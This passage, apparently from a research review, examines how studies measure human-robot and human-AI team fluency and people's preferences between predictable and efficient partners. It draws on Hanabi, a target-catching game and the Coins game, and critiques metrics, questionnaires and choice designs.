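- functional delay is the sum of (s − e) ÷ T over all the handovers, where e is the moment one partner finishes an action and s is the moment the other starts the action that depends on it.

Functional delay is negative when the second partner starts before the first has finished.

Suppose a robot brings three parts, one at a time, and a person fits each into a frame. Fitting a part takes 14 seconds after it arrives. An efficient robot takes short paths, but the person can't tell which part is coming. After each delivery they need 2 seconds to find the right slot, and the robot holds the part until they take it. A predictable robot takes longer paths, but the person can tell which part is coming and starts preparing the slot 4 seconds before it arrives.

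| | Efficient robot | Predictable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Parts arrive at | 10, 27 and 44 s | 11, 30 and 49 s |
| Robot active | 0–10, 12–27, 29–44 s | 0–49 s |
| Person active | 12–26, 29–43, 46–60 s | 7–25, 26–44, 45–63 s |
| Completion time | 60 s | 63 s |
| Human idle time | 18 s (30%) | 9 s (14%) |
| Robot idle time | 20 s (33%) | 14 s (22%) |
| Concurrent activity | 28 s (47%) | 40 s (63%) |
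| Functional delay | 3 × 2 = 6 s (10%) | 3 × −4 = −12 s (−19%) |

The predictable robot's team has less idle time, more concurrent activity and a shorter functional delay, but finishes 3 seconds later. The robot spends 9 more seconds moving, and the team saves only 6 seconds from the person no longer hesitating. The person also works for 54 seconds instead of 42 because preparing the slots takes effort, so lower idle time doesn't mean the person had an easier job.

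The four measures overlap, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Concurrent activity equals 100% minus the two idle times, plus the share of time when both partners are idle. For the efficient robot, that is 100 − 30 − 33 + 10 = 47%. Dividing by total time can also make a slow partner look more fluent. If the person had been idle for 18 seconds with each robot, their idle time would have been 30% with the efficient robot and 29% with the predictable one, only because the task took longer with the predictable robot. Researchers should report seconds as well as percentages. They should also list positive and negative delays separately, since a 4-second hesitation and a 4-second early start add up to zero.

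### Finding out why the person waited

Of the person's 18 idle seconds with the efficient robot, 12 are spent waiting for parts (10 at the start and 1 before each later delivery). For the other 6, the part has arrived but the person is still working out where it goes. A more predictable robot can remove this hesitation directly, but it can reduce the idle time spent waiting only by giving the person something useful to do in the meantime.

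Isaacson and colleagues provide a way to separate these causes. They represent a task as a temporal network, a set of moments with limits on the time between them. For example, the start and end of picking up an object might have to be between 0.5 and 3 seconds apart. Each subtask is a chain of actions by one partner. Further limits link the chains, so that nobody can pack an object before someone has fetched it.

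They proposed two more measures based on the network. Concurrent inactivity is the time when both partners are idle, which is 6 seconds with the efficient robot in the example and zero with the predictable one. Resource delay runs from the moment one partner is ready for an object to the moment the other makes it available. It is positive when the person has to wait for the object and negative when the object is available before the person is ready. The 12 seconds without a part are resource delay, and the 6 seconds of hesitation are functional delay.

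All of this requires the researcher to know when each action starts, which is harder with newer robots. *HABIT* (2026), a set of training data for robots that work around people, includes tests of robots whose learned controllers constantly produce small movements, so there is no clear moment when an action begins. The researchers instead measured "synchronization lag", the time from the person finishing a subtask to the robot reaching the target of its next one. This is easier to mark on a video, but it includes the robot's travel time, so a robot that sets off immediately on a longer, clearer path would score worse than one that takes a shorter path at the same speed.

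These measures don't suit some tasks. Matsumoto and Riek note in *Fluent Coordination in Proximate Human Robot Teaming* that the field has no standard measures of fluency, and that the common ones work less well when partners handle an object together or when the team has more than two members. Two partners carrying a stick, for example, are both active almost the whole time and never hand anything over. Yang and Mavrogiannis instead used a questionnaire and the person's average acceleration, expecting people to move suddenly when the robot surprised them. Acceleration did not differ significantly between the three robots, possibly because they moved slowly enough for people to change course calmly.

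### Whether the timing measures match people's experience

To test his measures, Hoffman showed people online videos of a simulated person and robot taking turns moving objects in a shared workspace, then asked them how fluent the teamwork looked. Human idle time and functional delay were significantly correlated with the ratings, while robot idle time and concurrent activity were not. Functional delay had the strongest correlation, and teamwork with shorter delays looked more fluent.

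Oddly, *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) reports that teamwork looked more fluent when the person was idle for longer. Hoffman speculated that viewers saw idle time as a welcome chance to rest. If so, the three-part example would divide these viewers, because the efficient robot gives the person more rest but the predictable one has shorter delays.

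Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a real robot and added the two measures from the temporal network. They made five sets of three videos, varying one aspect of the timing within each set. About 50 people watched each set and rated eight statements about the team. For each statement, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the ratings would be if the videos made a difference than if they didn't.

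The evidence favoured a difference in only seven of the 40 combinations of statement and video set, and only two had a Bayes factor above 3. The clearest result came from the set in which concurrent activity rose from 28% to 49% of the task while concurrent inactivity fell from 5.1% to 3.3%. Viewers agreed more that the team "worked fluently together" when the partners were active together for longer, with a Bayes factor of 18. Because the two measures changed together, it is unclear which one viewers were responding to. Functional delay, the best predictor in Hoffman's study, had only very weak effects on two statements. Human idle time had no effect on seven of the eight statements, but it varied only between 73% and 86%, so the person was mostly idle in every video.

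A more basic limitation of both studies is that the raters watched the task instead of doing it. People may feel differently about waiting when they have to do it themselves than when they see it on a screen. In *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes* (2023), 24 people sorted items with a robot, either taking turns or working at the same time. They found simultaneous work more fluent, which the researchers attribute mainly to lower human idle time, whereas Hoffman's viewers seemed to like higher human idle time. Working at the same time changes more than idle time, so the study doesn't isolate its effect. Still, researchers can't assume that cutting idle time will or won't make people feel that the team works better, so they have to ask the people who did the task.

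### Asking how fluent the teamwork felt

The usual questionnaire also comes from Hoffman's study. People rate how much they agree with eight statements, only two of which mention fluency. One is about whether the team worked fluently, and the other is about whether the robot helped it do so. Three describe the robot as unintelligent, untrustworthy or uncooperative. The rest cover the robot's commitment to the team's success, how much it contributed to that success, and whether the human mattered most. A robot that people think is clever could get a high total even if they repeatedly had to wait for it.

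An independent review in the HRI Scale Database, *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that Hoffman's fluency scale met 6 of 13 criteria (46%). Hoffman defined fluency, listed all the items, had enough respondents and reported tests of reliability and validity. The reviewers found no account of how he wrote the items or chose which to remove, and judged that the final ones don't capture fluency as he defined it. They also found no factor analysis, which checks whether answers reflect one underlying quality or several, so there is little reason to believe that the total score measures a single quality.

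The weakest statement, about the human's importance, didn't correlate with any of the timing measures, and Hoffman suggested that later studies could drop it. Yang and Mavrogiannis used the other seven statements, and the answers were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum). That consistency doesn't show what the scale measures, because people who like a robot may rate it well on everything.

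Performance could also have influenced their ratings, because they told participants, before handing out the questionnaire, how many of their three trials had succeeded. Someone who had just learned that they failed twice had good reason to rate the robot's contribution poorly, even if its movements had fit well with theirs. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about fluency before revealing the score, though people usually notice when they hit an obstacle.

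Another remedy is to report each statement separately, so that readers can distinguish fluency from trust or intelligence. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) does this for three versions of an AI teammate in a multitasking test, whose average scores for "worked fluently" were 4.68, 4.55 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale. *Exploring Subjective Well-Being in Human-Machine Interaction* plans to use a different fluency scale in factories, with six items grouped under the worker's emotions, the robot's contribution and the harmony of the team. The items on emotions would be the most useful for a study of trade-offs, because a preference that remains when performance is equal must come from something in the person's experience.

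### Counting fluency only once

The most serious mistake with these measures is to treat fluency as performance in one part of a study and as a benefit of predictability in another. Both treatments are common. *Productivity assessment in multi-human multi-robot manufacturing teams* (Di Matteo, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) discusses idle time and concurrent activity as measures of productivity, alongside the robot's error rate and the speed-up over a person working alone. Dragan and colleagues instead studied smoother coordination as one of the benefits of clearer robot motion for a team.

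In the three-part example, the person who chooses the predictable robot gives up 3 seconds. Suppose a researcher counts idle time as bad for performance and adds it to the completion time. The totals become 60 + 18 = 78 seconds for the efficient robot and 63 + 9 = 72 seconds for the predictable one, so the predictable robot now appears to perform better and the person appears to give up nothing. If the researcher then explains people's choices by saying that they accepted a slower robot in return for 9 seconds less waiting, the researcher has counted the same 9 seconds twice, first as better performance and then as the benefit people received for accepting worse performance.

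Idle time usually needs no separate place in the performance score because completion time already includes its effect. An employer who pays by the hour pays for the full 60 or 63 seconds a task takes, whether or not the person was busy throughout. Di Matteo and colleagues calculate that one person would need 233 seconds to assemble a skateboard, while two people and two robots could do it in 101 seconds, or in 143 if they worked more in sequence. The worse coordination adds 42 seconds to the completion time, so a separate penalty for the waiting that caused the delay would count it twice.

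Waiting sometimes does harm of its own, for example when a nurse who isn't needed could be helping another patient. The researcher can then include waiting in the score, as long as they set the rule beforehand and tell participants. If each idle second counts half as much as a second of total time, the efficient robot scores 60 + 9 = 69 and the predictable one 63 + 4.5 = 67.5. The predictable robot now has the better score, so people who choose it give up no performance under the study's rule, and the researcher can't also count the reduced waiting as something they gave up performance to get.

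Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, recommend evaluating AI systems by how well they work with people. They avoid the problem by separating three kinds of measure: the team's task performance, outcomes for the person (such as learning and mental effort), and collaborative fluency. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) comes close to this in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, by separately reporting the score, collisions per delivery and people's ratings of fluency. These measures still aren't fully independent. If two teams each collide ten times, but one makes five deliveries and the other makes ten, the second has half as many collisions per delivery, so it looks better coordinated partly because it scored more.

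Lasota and Shah (2015) also reported time and fluency separately, in an experiment comparing a robot that planned its movements around the person with one that took the shortest path. With the first robot, people finished 5.57% faster, and the distance between person and robot was 15.1% greater. Robot idle time fell by 17.3% and human idle time by 2.96%, while the time when both were moving rose by 19.9%. People also felt safer and more comfortable with this robot and were more satisfied with it as a teammate. The separate completion times show that people did not, on average, have to give up speed for the partner they liked better. With a single index of team quality, readers couldn't have distinguished this result from one in which people accepted a slower robot because it was more fluent.

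For a study of how much performance people would trade for predictability, the measures divide up as follows:

| Question | What to measure | Role in the trade |
|---|---|---|
| How much performance does the person give up? | Team score, or completion time together with success rate and errors | The price, E − P |
| Why does one team score higher? | Idle times, concurrent activity, functional delay and resource delay | Explains the price but adds nothing to it |
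| How did the teamwork feel? | Fluency ratings, statement by statement | A possible source of the residual preference, r |
| Could the person foresee the partner's actions? | Predictions made partway through the task | The manipulation check |

A short functional delay can't replace the manipulation check, because a team can look fluent even when the person can't predict what the robot will do. The person in the example starts early because they can foresee the next part, but someone else could start early by guessing, or because the robot always waits long enough for them to get ready.

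## Asking people which partner they prefer

Once researchers know how well teams do with each partner, the simplest way to find out which partner people prefer is to ask them. Most of the robot experiments described so far relied on such stated preferences. How much researchers can learn this way about the size of a preference depends partly on how they ask the question.

### Ratings, comparisons and forced choices

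The most common method is to have people rate each partner separately, just after working with it. They might rate how comfortable they felt on a seven-point scale, and the researcher compares the averages. Suppose the predictable partner gets 5.8 for comfort and the efficient one 4.6. Nobody can tell from that 1.2-step difference whether people would accept making one fewer part an hour or five fewer. People also use scales differently, so a step from 4 to 5 may mean more to one person than to another. Ratings are most useful in a study with many partners, where the researcher can check how closely the ratings follow the team score and perhaps try to convert rating steps into points.

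A head-to-head comparison puts both partners on one scale, with a strong preference for one at each end and no preference in the middle. Each person compares the two partners by their own standard, so it doesn't matter that some people rate more generously than others. But "strongly prefer" doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of task performance. One person might mean that they would give up a quarter of the team's score for that partner, and another that the choice was easy because nothing depended on it.

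In a forced choice, people pick one partner. The percentage who pick a partner measures how widespread the preference is, not how strong it is. Suppose 80% of people pick the predictable partner. The percentage would be the same whether they were each willing to give up half a part an hour for it or five parts. It could also be that 60% prefer the predictable partner and the other 40% don't care and pick at random, in which case half of those 40% will pick the predictable partner and bring the total to 80%.

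A researcher can include a specific loss in performance in the question, for example by asking whether people would still want the predictable partner if the team made two fewer parts an hour. The answers would at least be in units of task performance. But people lose nothing by saying yes, and they may be guessing about a loss they have never experienced.

### A clear preference between partners that scored alike

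The best-known result of this kind comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token on a hint about which of the partner's cards share a colour or number. The team tries to build five piles in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and the game ends early after three wrong plays. Because hints are limited, players have to work out why their partner gave a particular one.

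In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play Hanabi with two AI partners. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play's designers trained it to cooperate with new partners through reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for scoring well. Each averages 23 to 24 points when it plays with a copy of itself. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more.

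After a practice game, everyone played three games with each partner, in counterbalanced order and without knowing which was which. Participants rated 12 statements after each game, and at the end they answered eight questions comparing the two partners on a seven-point scale. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50.

Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it easier to understand and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable and the better player. They were divided only on mental workload, and some of those who found Other-Play less demanding had given up on working with it. One participant complained of giving it information that it "just throws away". Another, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers worked, got a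 headache from the stress of its bad play.

If the two partners really score the same, P equals E, so the result is evidence of a residual preference but not of a sacrifice. Someone who would give up a hundredth of a point to play with SmartBot gives the same answer as someone who would give up ten points.

Even as evidence of a residual preference, the result is limited, because a high p-value doesn't show that the two scores are equal. To show that they are nearly equal, a researcher would decide beforehand on the largest difference that could be ignored, such as one point a game, and test whether the data rule out anything bigger. This would be hard with 29 people, because some of them scored up to 57 points more with one partner than with the other over three games.

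The other qualification is that these participants thought SmartBot was the better player. Some may have preferred it because they expected to score more with it in future, which would be a reason based on performance, even if a mistaken one.

Four participants came closer to sacrificing task performance. They include the three who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play and the person with the highest total over all six games.

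| Participant | Three games with Other-Play | Three games with SmartBot | Difference per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 54 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 57 | 28 | 9.7 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 11.7 |

All four preferred SmartBot, and participants 6, 19 and 20 chose the most extreme answer on the scale. Practice doesn't explain the pattern, since all but participant 19 played with Other-Play first and should have been better at the game by the time they played with SmartBot.

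We still can't conclude that participant 20 valued playing with SmartBot at more than 11.7 points a game. Selecting people who did unusually well with Other-Play also selects for lucky deals, so the gap would probably have been smaller over their next three games. They may have suspected this, and none of them had to play another game with the partner they named.

### Who disliked the learned partner, and why

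The preference for SmartBot came mainly from experienced players. Siu and colleagues divided the participants into 19 experts and 10 novices by self-reported experience. Both groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Novices rated Other-Play about as well as SmartBot, while experts rated it much lower on teamwork, comfort and how well the partners understood each other. Any average over all 29 participants therefore depends on how many of them were experts.

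Predictability may explain this. Experienced players know what a hint usually means, and Other-Play sometimes meant something else. Some versions use a colour hint to signal that the fifth card will be discarded, which no person could guess without watching many games. Novices have fewer expectations for such a partner to break. Experience also correlated significantly with score in games with SmartBot (0.25) but not with Other-Play (0.19), which the researchers take as further support, as if experts couldn't use their knowledge with the learned agent. But the two correlations are too close to show a real difference between the partners.

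The study also has no proper manipulation check. The researchers never paused a game to ask participants what the agent would do next. Instead, they used the question about which agent was more "reliable" to measure predictability, but someone can foresee that a partner will ignore every hint and still call it unreliable.

In the ratings after each game, trust and reliability didn't differ significantly between the agents, but when people compared the agents directly at the end, they favoured SmartBot on both. Direct comparison may be more sensitive to small differences. People may also have decided which agent they liked and then favoured it on every question.

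### A larger Hanabi study

A follow-up by some of the same researchers makes it hard to maintain that people prefer rule-based partners to learned ones because they are easier to predict, as the 2021 result is often taken to show. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) recruited 241 people and paid them for each point they scored. Each person played with two agents from a set of eight, which included one that moved at random. This time people rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally, and some of the learned agents were among the best rated.

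The mix of players may explain part of the change, since the novices in the first study also rated the two agents about equally. The follow-up also used a different measure, a teamwork rating that adds up answers to six questions, while the clearest results in 2021 were from direct comparisons. The earlier preference came from one pair of agents and a small group of mostly experienced players, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how people feel about learned partners in general.

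The researchers then examined which properties of the agents went with better ratings. Without the random agent, the correlation between team score and the teamwork rating was only 0.20, so differences in score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.20² = 0.04). Excluding that agent makes the test fairer, because everyone can be expected to score badly with a random partner and dislike it, which alone would raise the correlation. The correlation is surprisingly low for people who were paid by the point, especially since one of the six questions was about how well they expected the team to perform.

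A low correlation, however, doesn't mean that people would willingly give up points. It measures how scattered the ratings are, and luck with the cards adds a lot of scatter in Hanabi. A few games are a poor guide to a partner's ability, so people might care a great deal about how well a partner plays and still give ratings that follow the score only loosely.

More surprisingly for anyone who thinks people want predictable partners, agents whose actions were more varied got better ratings, with a correlation of 0.30. But variety and unpredictability are different things. One way to measure variety is the entropy of the agent's actions,

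−Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is how often the agent takes action a. What matters for predictability is p(a | k), the probability of each action given k, everything the person knows at the time. Imagine three Hanabi partners:

- one discards a card every turn, so both its variety and the person's uncertainty are zero;
- one plays a card whenever the person has just hinted that it is safe, and otherwise gives a hint. If each happens half the time, its variety is 1 bit, but a person who knows the rule is never uncertain;
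- one tosses a coin to decide between playing and hinting, so its variety and the person's uncertainty are both 1 bit.

Most people would presumably prefer the second partner, which is as varied as the third and, for someone who knows the rule, as predictable as the first. The correlation therefore doesn't show that people like being surprised, but it does show that a researcher can't make a good "predictable partner" simply by having it repeat the same few actions.

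The teamwork rating also makes the trade harder to measure, because two of its six ingredients are predictability and trust. Someone who noticed that a partner was more predictable but didn't care would still give it a higher rating, and so would appear to like it more.

### Turning down the partner with the best team score

Neither Hanabi study shows people preferring a partner known to lower the team's score. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Karny and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing this. In its experiment, a person and an AI agent play a game where each steers a marker around a circular area to catch moving targets worth up to 15 points. The person clicks on a target, and their marker heads for the best place to intercept it. The screen shows each player's score and the team's total.

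The researchers made five agents from the same planning program, which searches for the best sequence of up to three targets. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the 287 who gave complete responses. Each person played with two of the agents under two limits, at most five targets on the screen and at most 15. They played one three-minute round with each agent under each limit. After playing with both agents under each limit, they rated both on eight statements and had to pick the one they preferred. The agents changed colour halfway through, so that people would treat them as new.

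| Agent | How it behaves | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Takes the best sequence for itself, whatever the person is doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves out targets that the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | As Omit, and keeps to the half of the area away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | As Omit, and waits about as long as the person does before choosing a new target | 50% | 54% |
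| Bottom-Feeder | As Omit, and goes for the targets worth least | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant agent was clearly unpopular. If the researchers used the ten possible pairs equally often, each of the agent's two percentages is based on about 115 choices and has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The percentages for single pairs are much less certain because each is based on only about 29 choices.

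Whether people gave up any performance depended on the number of targets. With many targets, teams with the Omit agent scored slightly higher than teams with the Ignorant one, though the difference could be due to chance. The 71% who picked Omit over Ignorant therefore gave up nothing on average. With few targets, teams with the Ignorant agent scored highest, but 82% of people still picked Omit over it.

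The loss seems to have been small, because Mayer and colleagues describe the Omit agent's teams as close behind. Their March 2025 text plots team scores as shares of the points available instead of listing them, so it shows the order of the agents but not the gap in points. An agent that stays out of the way gives the person more to catch, which partly explains the small loss. The journal version, *Human–AI collaboration*, asks whether designers can use this effect by accepting a slightly worse agent in return for better human performance and more approval.

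People's choices about the other agents hint at how much the team score mattered to them. With few targets, teams with the Bottom-Feeder scored lower than teams with Ignorant or Omit, so picking it over Ignorant meant a larger loss in team score than picking Omit did. Yet 82% of people picked the Bottom-Feeder over Ignorant, the same share as picked Omit. The shares for Divide and Delay were 76% and 79%. If people had been weighing the team score against what they liked about each partner, fewer should have accepted the larger loss, unless the Bottom-Feeder had other attractions that made up for it.

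Participants had little reason to consider the team's score when choosing a partner. Everyone received $5 regardless of the score, and their choice didn't affect whom they played with next. They had also seen only one round with each agent at that setting, with targets that appeared at random, so they could easily have missed a small difference in what the teams would score on average.

Mayer and colleagues go further and conclude that the scores didn't drive people's preferences. They modelled the choices with

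log(P(X) ÷ P(Y)) = β₀ + β₁(X₁ − Y₁) + β₂(X₂ − Y₂) + …,

where P(X) is the probability of choosing agent X over agent Y, the terms in brackets are differences between the agents in features such as score, and each β is the weight of that feature. For the person's score and the agent's score, the Bayes factors were between 0.77 and 1.43. By the paper's own standard, a Bayes factor has to be below one third to count as moderate evidence that a feature has no effect. Values near 1 mean that the data hardly favour either answer, so people may have cared about the scores to some degree.

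### Why the target game doesn't put a size on predictability

Even a precise gap in team score would not measure what predictability was worth in this game. Ratings of one of the eight statements, "I understood the bot's intentions", did not differ between the five agents. On nearly every other statement, the Ignorant agent's ratings differed from those of the other four. If people understood it as well as the others, its unpopularity must have come from something else, such as their dislike of unequal scores or of having targets taken from them.

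The design of the game makes this result unsurprising. Whichever agent people had, a marker on the screen showed which target it was heading for. To avoid erratic movement, all five agents also switched to a new plan only if it was worth at least 20% more than the current one. The researchers chose 20% after pilot studies in which people found agents with a lower threshold too erratic and those with a higher one too rigid.

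The statement is an imperfect manipulation check because it is about intentions in general, and someone who can see an agent's current target may still not know which one it will go for next. The Ignorant agent may even have been the easiest to predict in some ways, because it never changed its plans to accommodate the person. A direct test would be to hide the marker at certain moments and ask people to click on the agent's next target.

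When there were many targets, people tended to choose whichever of their two agents they felt they understood better (a Bayes factor of 5.2). By the model's estimate, each extra step on the rating scale multiplied the odds of choosing an agent by about 1.5, though the range of plausible values includes no effect. So understanding may have mattered to some people, even though it can't explain why the Ignorant agent did so badly overall.

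The switching threshold would be a good starting point for a study of predictability itself. A researcher could take one agent, such as Omit, and make versions that switch plans for any improvement, for a 20% improvement or for a 50% improvement. These would look the same and treat the person's targets the same way, but differ in how often they switched plans. The versions that switch more readily might also catch more points, which would create the performance gap needed to study this trade.

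### What else an answer can reflect

People in an experiment sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. The first Hanabi study had fairly good protection against this. Participants didn't know which agent was which, and the result was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. MIT Lincoln Laboratory also points out that the researchers had built neither agent. But only the participants were blinded, and the sessions took place over video calls, where a researcher's tone could have given something away.

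The wording of the target game study was more likely to influence which partner people chose. Mayer and colleagues told participants that the study was about playing alongside a collaborative AI robot. Before choosing, participants rated both agents on a list that began with "The bot and I were a team". This could have suggested that a good partner behaves like a teammate, and many people then explained their choices in those terms.

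Asking for ratings before the choice can also make the ratings look more important than they are. In the target game, a model using the eight ratings predicted 84% of choices correctly with few targets and 81% with many, compared with 62% for a model using scores and other recorded behaviour. Mayer and colleagues infer that the ratings capture things not reflected in the recorded behaviour. That is probably true, but people who have just rated one agent higher may also feel they ought to choose it. Having half the participants choose before they rate would show how large this effect is.

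The order in which people meet the partners affects both scores and answers. In the first Hanabi study, people scored significantly higher in their second set of games, whichever partner they had.

In the target game, the term β₀ measures any general preference for the agent that people met first. In the model based on ratings, it was 1.07 when there were many targets, so someone who rated both agents the same had a 75% chance of choosing the first one (e^1.07 ÷ (1 + e^1.07) = 0.75). With few targets, the chance was about 53%, and the estimate was consistent with no bias. Counterbalancing stops such a bias from favouring a particular agent on average, but doesn't remove the bias from each person's answer. A researcher who read every choice as a considered judgement of the agents would overestimate how much people cared about the differences between them.

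Perhaps the hardest problem is separating how much people like a partner from how capable they think it is. In the first Hanabi study, ratings of how well the team was playing correlated weakly with the score (0.28), but ratings of how well the agent was playing did not correlate significantly with it. People who found Other-Play annoying may have concluded that it was bad at the game, or the other way round. McKee and colleagues found that impressions of an agent's warmth and competence predicted people's preferences better than the score did, so researchers can't treat those impressions as noise.

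The target game gives some evidence that people can consider an agent competent and still not want to play with it. With few targets, people rated the Ignorant agent as competent as the Divide and Delay agents, but chose it over Divide only 24% of the time and over Delay only 21% of the time.

Better questionnaires may help to separate these impressions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses data from 409 people in three studies to develop two scales, one for how cooperative a partner seems and another for how much people feel they are a team. In one study, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. Including a human partner gives the ratings a reference point. For example, if the learned agent scores one point below the rule-based agent, that gap looks larger when the human scores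 half a point above the rule-based agent than when the human scores three points above it.

The most direct remedy is to ask participants, before they name a partner, how many points they would expect to score in another game with each. Someone who expects 17 points with the learned agent and 15 with the rule-based one, but still names the rule-based one, prefers a partner they expect to score worse with. If the two estimates were reversed, the same choice would be consistent with wanting a higher score. These estimates would have shown how many of the people who preferred SmartBot thought they were choosing the better-scoring partner.

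## Letting people choose a partner when the choice counts

People who name a preferred partner in a questionnaire don't have to work with it afterwards. In a partner-choice experiment they do, usually for money, so the choice is a revealed preference. The method is well established in evolutionary biology and behavioural economics, and McKee and colleagues brought it to work with AI agents. It has four steps:

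1. The person plays a paid round with a partner, or with each of several partners.
2. The researcher announces that another paid round follows.
3. The person chooses whom to play it with. In some studies they can also choose to play alone.
4. The person plays the round as chosen, and the researcher pays them for the result.

Making the choice count limits how much the wish to please the experimenter affects the results. Someone who suspects that the researchers favour a certain partner can name it in a questionnaire without losing anything. If the choice counts, they would have to spend a round with a partner they don't want and might earn less. But this protection is weaker when the stakes are small. At 2 cents a point, which McKee and colleagues paid in their partner-choice study, turning down a partner worth five extra points costs 10 cents, an amount many people would give up to be polite.

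Curiosity can also affect the choice, especially if one option is new. A person with many rounds left has a good financial reason to try an unfamiliar partner, because they can use what they learn in later rounds. That reason disappears if the choice applies only to the last round, though some people will still want to see what the other option is like.

A third problem is that many studies collect only one choice per person. If 60% of people choose the predictable partner, those people might choose it every time and the rest never, or everyone might choose it six times out of ten. Only repeated choices by the same people can distinguish these cases.

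### Playing again or playing alone

In the Coins game, taking a coin in the other player's colour earns 1 point but costs that player 2. McKee and colleagues trained agents to maximise

U = r_self cos θ + r_other sin θ,

where r_self is the agent's own reward, r_other is the other player's, and θ sets how much the agent cares about each. Selfish agents had θ = 0°, so only their own reward counted and taking the other player's coin was worth 1. Prosocial agents had θ = 45°, which gives both rewards a weight of 0.71. For them, taking the other player's coin was worth 0.71 × 1 − 0.71 × 2 = −0.71, and they learned to leave it. Each type came in a steady version and a clumsy one that moved at random half of the time.

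The first two studies, with 101 and 99 people, measured stated preferences. Everyone played 12 one-minute rounds, three with each of the four agents. After each round they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was, and after every second round they said which of the last two agents they preferred. The first study paid 10 cents a point. The second paid 2 cents a point but added 2 points to every outcome, so that nobody could lose points. McKee and colleagues added the points because people react more strongly to losses than to equal gains.

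The third study used the same rules as the second but measured a revealed preference. Each of 301 people played one round with a randomly chosen agent and rated it. They then learned that they would play another round and could choose to play it with the same agent or alone. Because they didn't know about this choice during the first round, it couldn't have affected how they played.

McKee and colleagues compared how well three kinds of information explained people's preferences. The table shows how well each model fit, where 0 means the model explains nothing and 1 is a perfect fit. They used a different formula in the third study, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

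| Study | Outcome | Person's score | Which agents they met | Rated warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stated preference | 0.363 | 0.362 | 0.436 |
| Second | Stated preference | 0.214 | 0.403 | 0.496 |
| Third | Choice to play again | 0.101 | 0.188 | 0.242 |

People's impressions of the agents predicted their preferences best in all three studies, mainly because of warmth. In the third, each extra step of rated warmth multiplied the odds of playing with the agent again by 2.10, which would raise a 50% probability to 68% (2.10 ÷ 3.10). In the model based on score alone, each point multiplied the odds by 1.06, so ten more points, worth 20 cents, would raise the probability from 50% to 64%.

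Warmth and score are measured in different units, so the researchers also put both into one model on a standardised scale. An increase of one standard deviation in warmth multiplied the odds by 2.27, compared with 1.47 for the same increase in score.

The stated and revealed results broadly agreed, which McKee and colleagues take as evidence that people mean what they say about agents. But while people in the first two studies liked an agent less the more competent they thought it was (odds ratios of 0.78 and 0.81), competence had no significant effect on the choice to play again. The stated and revealed results also came from different people answering different questions. Those in the first two studies compared two agents after several rounds, while those in the third compared one agent with playing alone after a single round. We therefore don't know whether a particular person's questionnaire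 answer would have matched their choice.

### Why warmth could be a guide to earnings

Participants in the Coins studies never saw their total score. The screen showed only the three most recent coins that anyone had picked up, so a weak link between score and choice could mean that people didn't know how well they had done. The studies therefore don't show that people gave up money for a warm partner.

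The score from a single minute also depends on where the coins appear. Someone who saw the agent leave their coins alone learned something about the next round that the score might not reflect. In the third study, the person earned 3 points for each coin they took and 2 for each coin of its own colour that the agent took, but nothing when the agent took one of theirs. An agent that seemed warm was therefore probably a more profitable partner than one that seemed cold, so even a person who cared only about money could have used warmth to choose.

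The value of playing alone was even harder to judge. The size of the room and the rate at which coins appeared imply about 18 coins per round, half in each colour. If the person and a steady prosocial agent each collected every coin in their own colour, the person would earn 9 × 3 + 9 × 2 = 45 points. A person playing alone would have to collect 15 of the 18 coins to match that. Participants had played alone only in a short practice round in a much smaller room, so they had little idea whether they could. In the earlier notation, they knew neither P nor E when they chose.

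### Errors that make a partner both worse and harder to predict

The clumsy agents' random moves made them impossible to foresee but also worse at the game, so these agents don't test predictability alone. People noticed the difference in skill, and in the third study they gave steady agents an average competence rating of 2.75 and clumsy ones 1.95. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to predict an agent's next move, so there is no manipulation check for predictability.

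The conflict in the game makes it harder to tell whether predictability affects people's choices. A clumsy selfish agent takes fewer of the person's coins, while a clumsy prosocial one takes some by accident. These effects on the score could explain a preference for or against the clumsy agents even if predictability played no part.

An experiment on learning by watching others comes closer to separating the two. In *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?*, Morishita, Murawski and colleagues (2025) had people watch two simulated partners choose repeatedly between three options that paid off 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. Participants then picked one partner to watch while they attempted the same kind of task themselves. They couldn't see the results of their own choices, so they had to rely on the partner. Each participant repeated the whole procedure four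 times, picking a partner each time.

The partners learned in the same way but differed in how randomly they acted. In a standard model of this kind, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × the option's learned value), so a lower β means more random behaviour. The steady partner had β = 20 and the noisy one β = 1.5. Once both have learned the true payoffs, the steady partner picks the best option 99% of the time and the noisy one only 46%. This makes the steady partner much easier to predict, but it also earns a reward more often, 75% of the time compared with 56%.

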